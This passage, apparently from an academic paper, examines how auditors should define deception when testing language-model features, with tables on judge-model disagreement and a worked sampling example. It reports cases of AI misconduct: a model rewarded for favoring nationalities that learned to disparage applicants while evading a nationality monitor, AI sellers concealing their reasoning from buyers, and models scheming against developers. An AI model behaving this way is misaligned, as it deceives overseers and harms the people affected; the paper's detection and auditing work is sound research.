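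Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie what a state represents to its function. Philosophers originally explained such functions by evolution, but Nicholas Shea argues that they can also come from learning and design. For a language model, the function would presumably come from training. Detecting insincere speech in plays helps a model predict text as much as detecting real lies does. A feature's function might therefore cover both, and an auditor looking for fraud would still need a narrower concept.

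### The purpose standard

1. An audit exists to find or prevent a particular harm.
2. For the audit, two cases belong together if they contribute to that harm in the same way.
3. The harm therefore determines which respects count.
4. So the harm should define the concept.

This argument meets Goodman's demand that anyone who calls two things similar should say in what respect. It also has partial philosophical support from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call explanations value-laden because the best one depends on its intended use. Guaranteeing safety, for example, requires a more precise explanation than rough steering does. But they are discussing how detailed an explanation should be, not which cases fall under a concept.

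Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits. One hides dangerous abilities, such as writing malware, from regulators. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three conceal information, so an auditor might call them all deceptive, but Williams and colleagues would remove only the first. They suggest asking how much the person loses, whether they have a right to know, whether concealment protects them, and what the two parties normally expect of each other.

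Smith and colleagues narrow their own concept to fit a purpose. They leave out flattery by chatbots, although it can harm people, because ordinary tests can measure it. A detector would be more useful for strategic deception, because a model that deceives strategically might try to defeat those tests.

Smith and colleagues also describe a case where the verdict depends on the purpose of the audit. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications and rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored backgrounds more critically. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether a detector for strategic deception should flag this, because the model may have learned a habit without any plan to fool the monitor. An auditor looking for discrimination would flag it whether or not the model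 had such a plan.

The main objection is that people may disagree about the harm. Williams and colleagues report that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. A weaker definition also counts answers that persistently mislead users, whatever the model's motives. The stricter definition suits a search for scheming and the weaker one suits consumer protection, so an auditor who has to protect both developers and customers would need to choose one or run two audits.

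People who agree on a purpose may also still not group cases by it. Chi and colleagues asked everyone to sort problems by method of solution, but the novices still sorted them by disks and slopes. Someone asked to label harmful deception could likewise rely on obvious signs such as false statements.

Even experts have to turn the purpose into a test, and that test may be too narrow. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a monitor flagged negotiation messages in which an AI seller concealed or contradicted its internal reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the monitor may miss a strategic omission that involves no explicit contradiction, and may flag a seller that is merely confused. The car seller's true but misleading statement could therefore pass, even though the purpose was to prevent harm to buyers.

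Finally, an audit for one harm can miss others. Researchers found that a model trained on insecure code became malicious more generally. Someone checking that model for insecure code would have had no reason to look for general malice.

The purpose standard is still the best of the three for deciding what belongs to the concept, because it gives a reason for including or excluding the bluff. The human standard doesn't resolve the disagreement, and the model standard shows only how the model treats bluffs. But identifying a harm doesn't define it or supply test cases, so people and the audited model are both still needed.

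### A division of labor

One way to combine the standards is to let people decide what counts as a member, with the harm in mind, and use the model's similarity to choose which cases to test. An audit could work like this:

1. The people responsible for the audit name the harm, write a definition, and rule on known disputes such as the bluff.
2. The auditor collects texts that the definition covers, along with texts that it narrowly excludes.
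3. The auditor searches a large unlabeled collection for texts that the model treats like these, using activations from several layers.
4. People apply the definition to what the search finds. Judge models can reduce the reading, but people decide the cases on which the judges disagree.
5. The auditor reports results for each kind of text separately. If a new case shows that the definition misses the harm, people revise it and relabel the earlier cases.

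The second and third steps catch opposite mistakes. People will think of misleading truths whether or not the feature is active on them, so their list can show that the feature covers too little. The model's neighbors can show that it covers too much, because they may include texts that nobody would have thought to compare with lies.

The last step resembles what Chalmers calls conceptual engineering, in which researchers gradually refine everyday categories such as belief to make them more useful for explaining AI systems. Chalmers, like Williams and colleagues, also defends explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims can call for different explanations of the same thing. On that view, researchers don't have to choose between explaining what the model does and explaining which behavior is harmful.

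Parts of this procedure already exist. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains lie detectors on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, labeled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. In one of the paper's checks, Claude Fable 5 applies a written definition, and the model's verdicts serve as the "ground truth". People have settled the definition used in that check, but a judge model still determines what falls under it.

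Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) show in *ASSERT* how much that can matter. In their method, researchers describe the behavior that worries them, a language model drafts a detailed definition, and the researchers edit it before any tests run. Their example is misrepresentation in conversation, which includes implying more than the available facts support. They combined six kinds of misrepresentation with four situations and wrote five scenarios for each combination, making 120 conversations per system. Three judge models then applied the same scoring rules. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each judge passed.

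| Judge | Testing GPT-5.5 | Testing Opus 4.7 | Testing Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

The judges don't all rank the three systems in the same order, and two of them put their own model first. Rerunning the GPT-5.5 conversations with the same settings gave results between 82% and 87%, so chance doesn't explain the larger gaps.

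Similar totals can also hide disagreement. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score, but they disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations and both flagged only ten. Opus more often flagged mild concessions under pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual slips. So a judge's own standard still affects the results even when the definition is written down. But people could easily read and decide the 26 disputed conversations, as the fourth step recommends.

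Fogliato and colleagues don't use the tested system's notion of similarity to find cases. They acknowledge that if their generator never produces a kind of situation, that kind can't affect the result. The third step is meant to reduce this gap.

### The bluff in two audits

Suppose one auditor is checking a sales assistant and another is looking for signs that a model schemes against its developers. Both examine the feature that activates on the outright lie, the misleading truth and the poker bluff.

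| Question | Who answers it | Sales audit | Scheming audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the harm? | People | Customers act on false beliefs without having accepted the risk | The model misleads its developers to get its way |
| Does the bluff count? | People, using the definition | No, because the players consented | Yes, because the speaker acts in order to create a false belief |
| Which other texts does the model treat like the bluff? | The audited model, through its activations and causal tests | Same answer for both | Same answer for both |
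| How well does the feature fit (IoU)? | The auditor, by comparing the two | 2/3 | 3/3 |

The same feature has a false alarm in the first audit and none in the second. Each auditor only has to say which definition they used, so that nobody takes a result from one audit as an answer to the other's question. Neither has to claim that bluffs are deception in general.

A sales assistant may never play poker, so the false alarm could look unimportant. The model's similarity helps here. Suppose a search finds 1,000 texts that activate the feature, and they form four clusters:

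| Cluster | Texts in the collection | Texts sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Flat lies | 700 | 10 |
| Misleading truths | 200 | 10 |
| Bluffs in games | 80 | 10 |
| Haggling ("this is my final offer") | 20 | 10 |

More than a third of random samples of 50 texts would contain no haggling. Taking ten texts from each cluster guarantees that people will see it. They then have to decide whether a customer who haggles has agreed to be misled about the final price, a question that matters much more to a sales audit than poker does.

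The auditor must correct for this way of sampling by weighting each cluster by its size. Suppose people rule that neither bluffs nor haggling counts as deception. Half of the 40 sampled texts are then false alarms, but these two clusters make up only 100 of the 1,000 texts, so the false-alarm rate in the whole collection is 10%.

### Where the proposal still fails

The search finds only what the model represents near the starting texts. Smith and colleagues point out that strategic deception and learned reflexes may have little in common internally, so a search that starts from one may never reach the other. Using several layers helps, but the search still won't test a kind of deception that nobody listed and that the model represents elsewhere.

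People also can't apply some definitions without evidence about the model. Both definitions of deception require the speaker to know that the statement misleads, and whether a language model knows this depends on its internal states. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein propose four criteria for treating a model's internal state as a belief and argue that a state can meet them to different degrees. If they are right, some cases will have no clear verdict even under an agreed definition. A company could avoid the problem by counting any answer that misleads customers as deception, but this would include honest mistakes and wouldn't help an auditor who is looking for intent.

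Some of the model's concepts may be impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts" and conjecture, without arguing for it, that few or none of them are important to a model's behavior. If a harm did depend on an alien concept, people could still judge the model's actions by their results, but they might not recognize the danger in advance.

The proposal also leaves open which people should write the definition. A company that sells cars may prefer a narrow definition of deception, while its customers may prefer a broad one. Fogliato and colleagues involve outside stakeholders when the application warrants it, but acknowledge that editing a definition moves the choices into the written specification rather than removing them. Customers could at least read the specification and see that it doesn't count, for example, failing to mention a problem with the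 brakes, but they would still need some way to get it changed.
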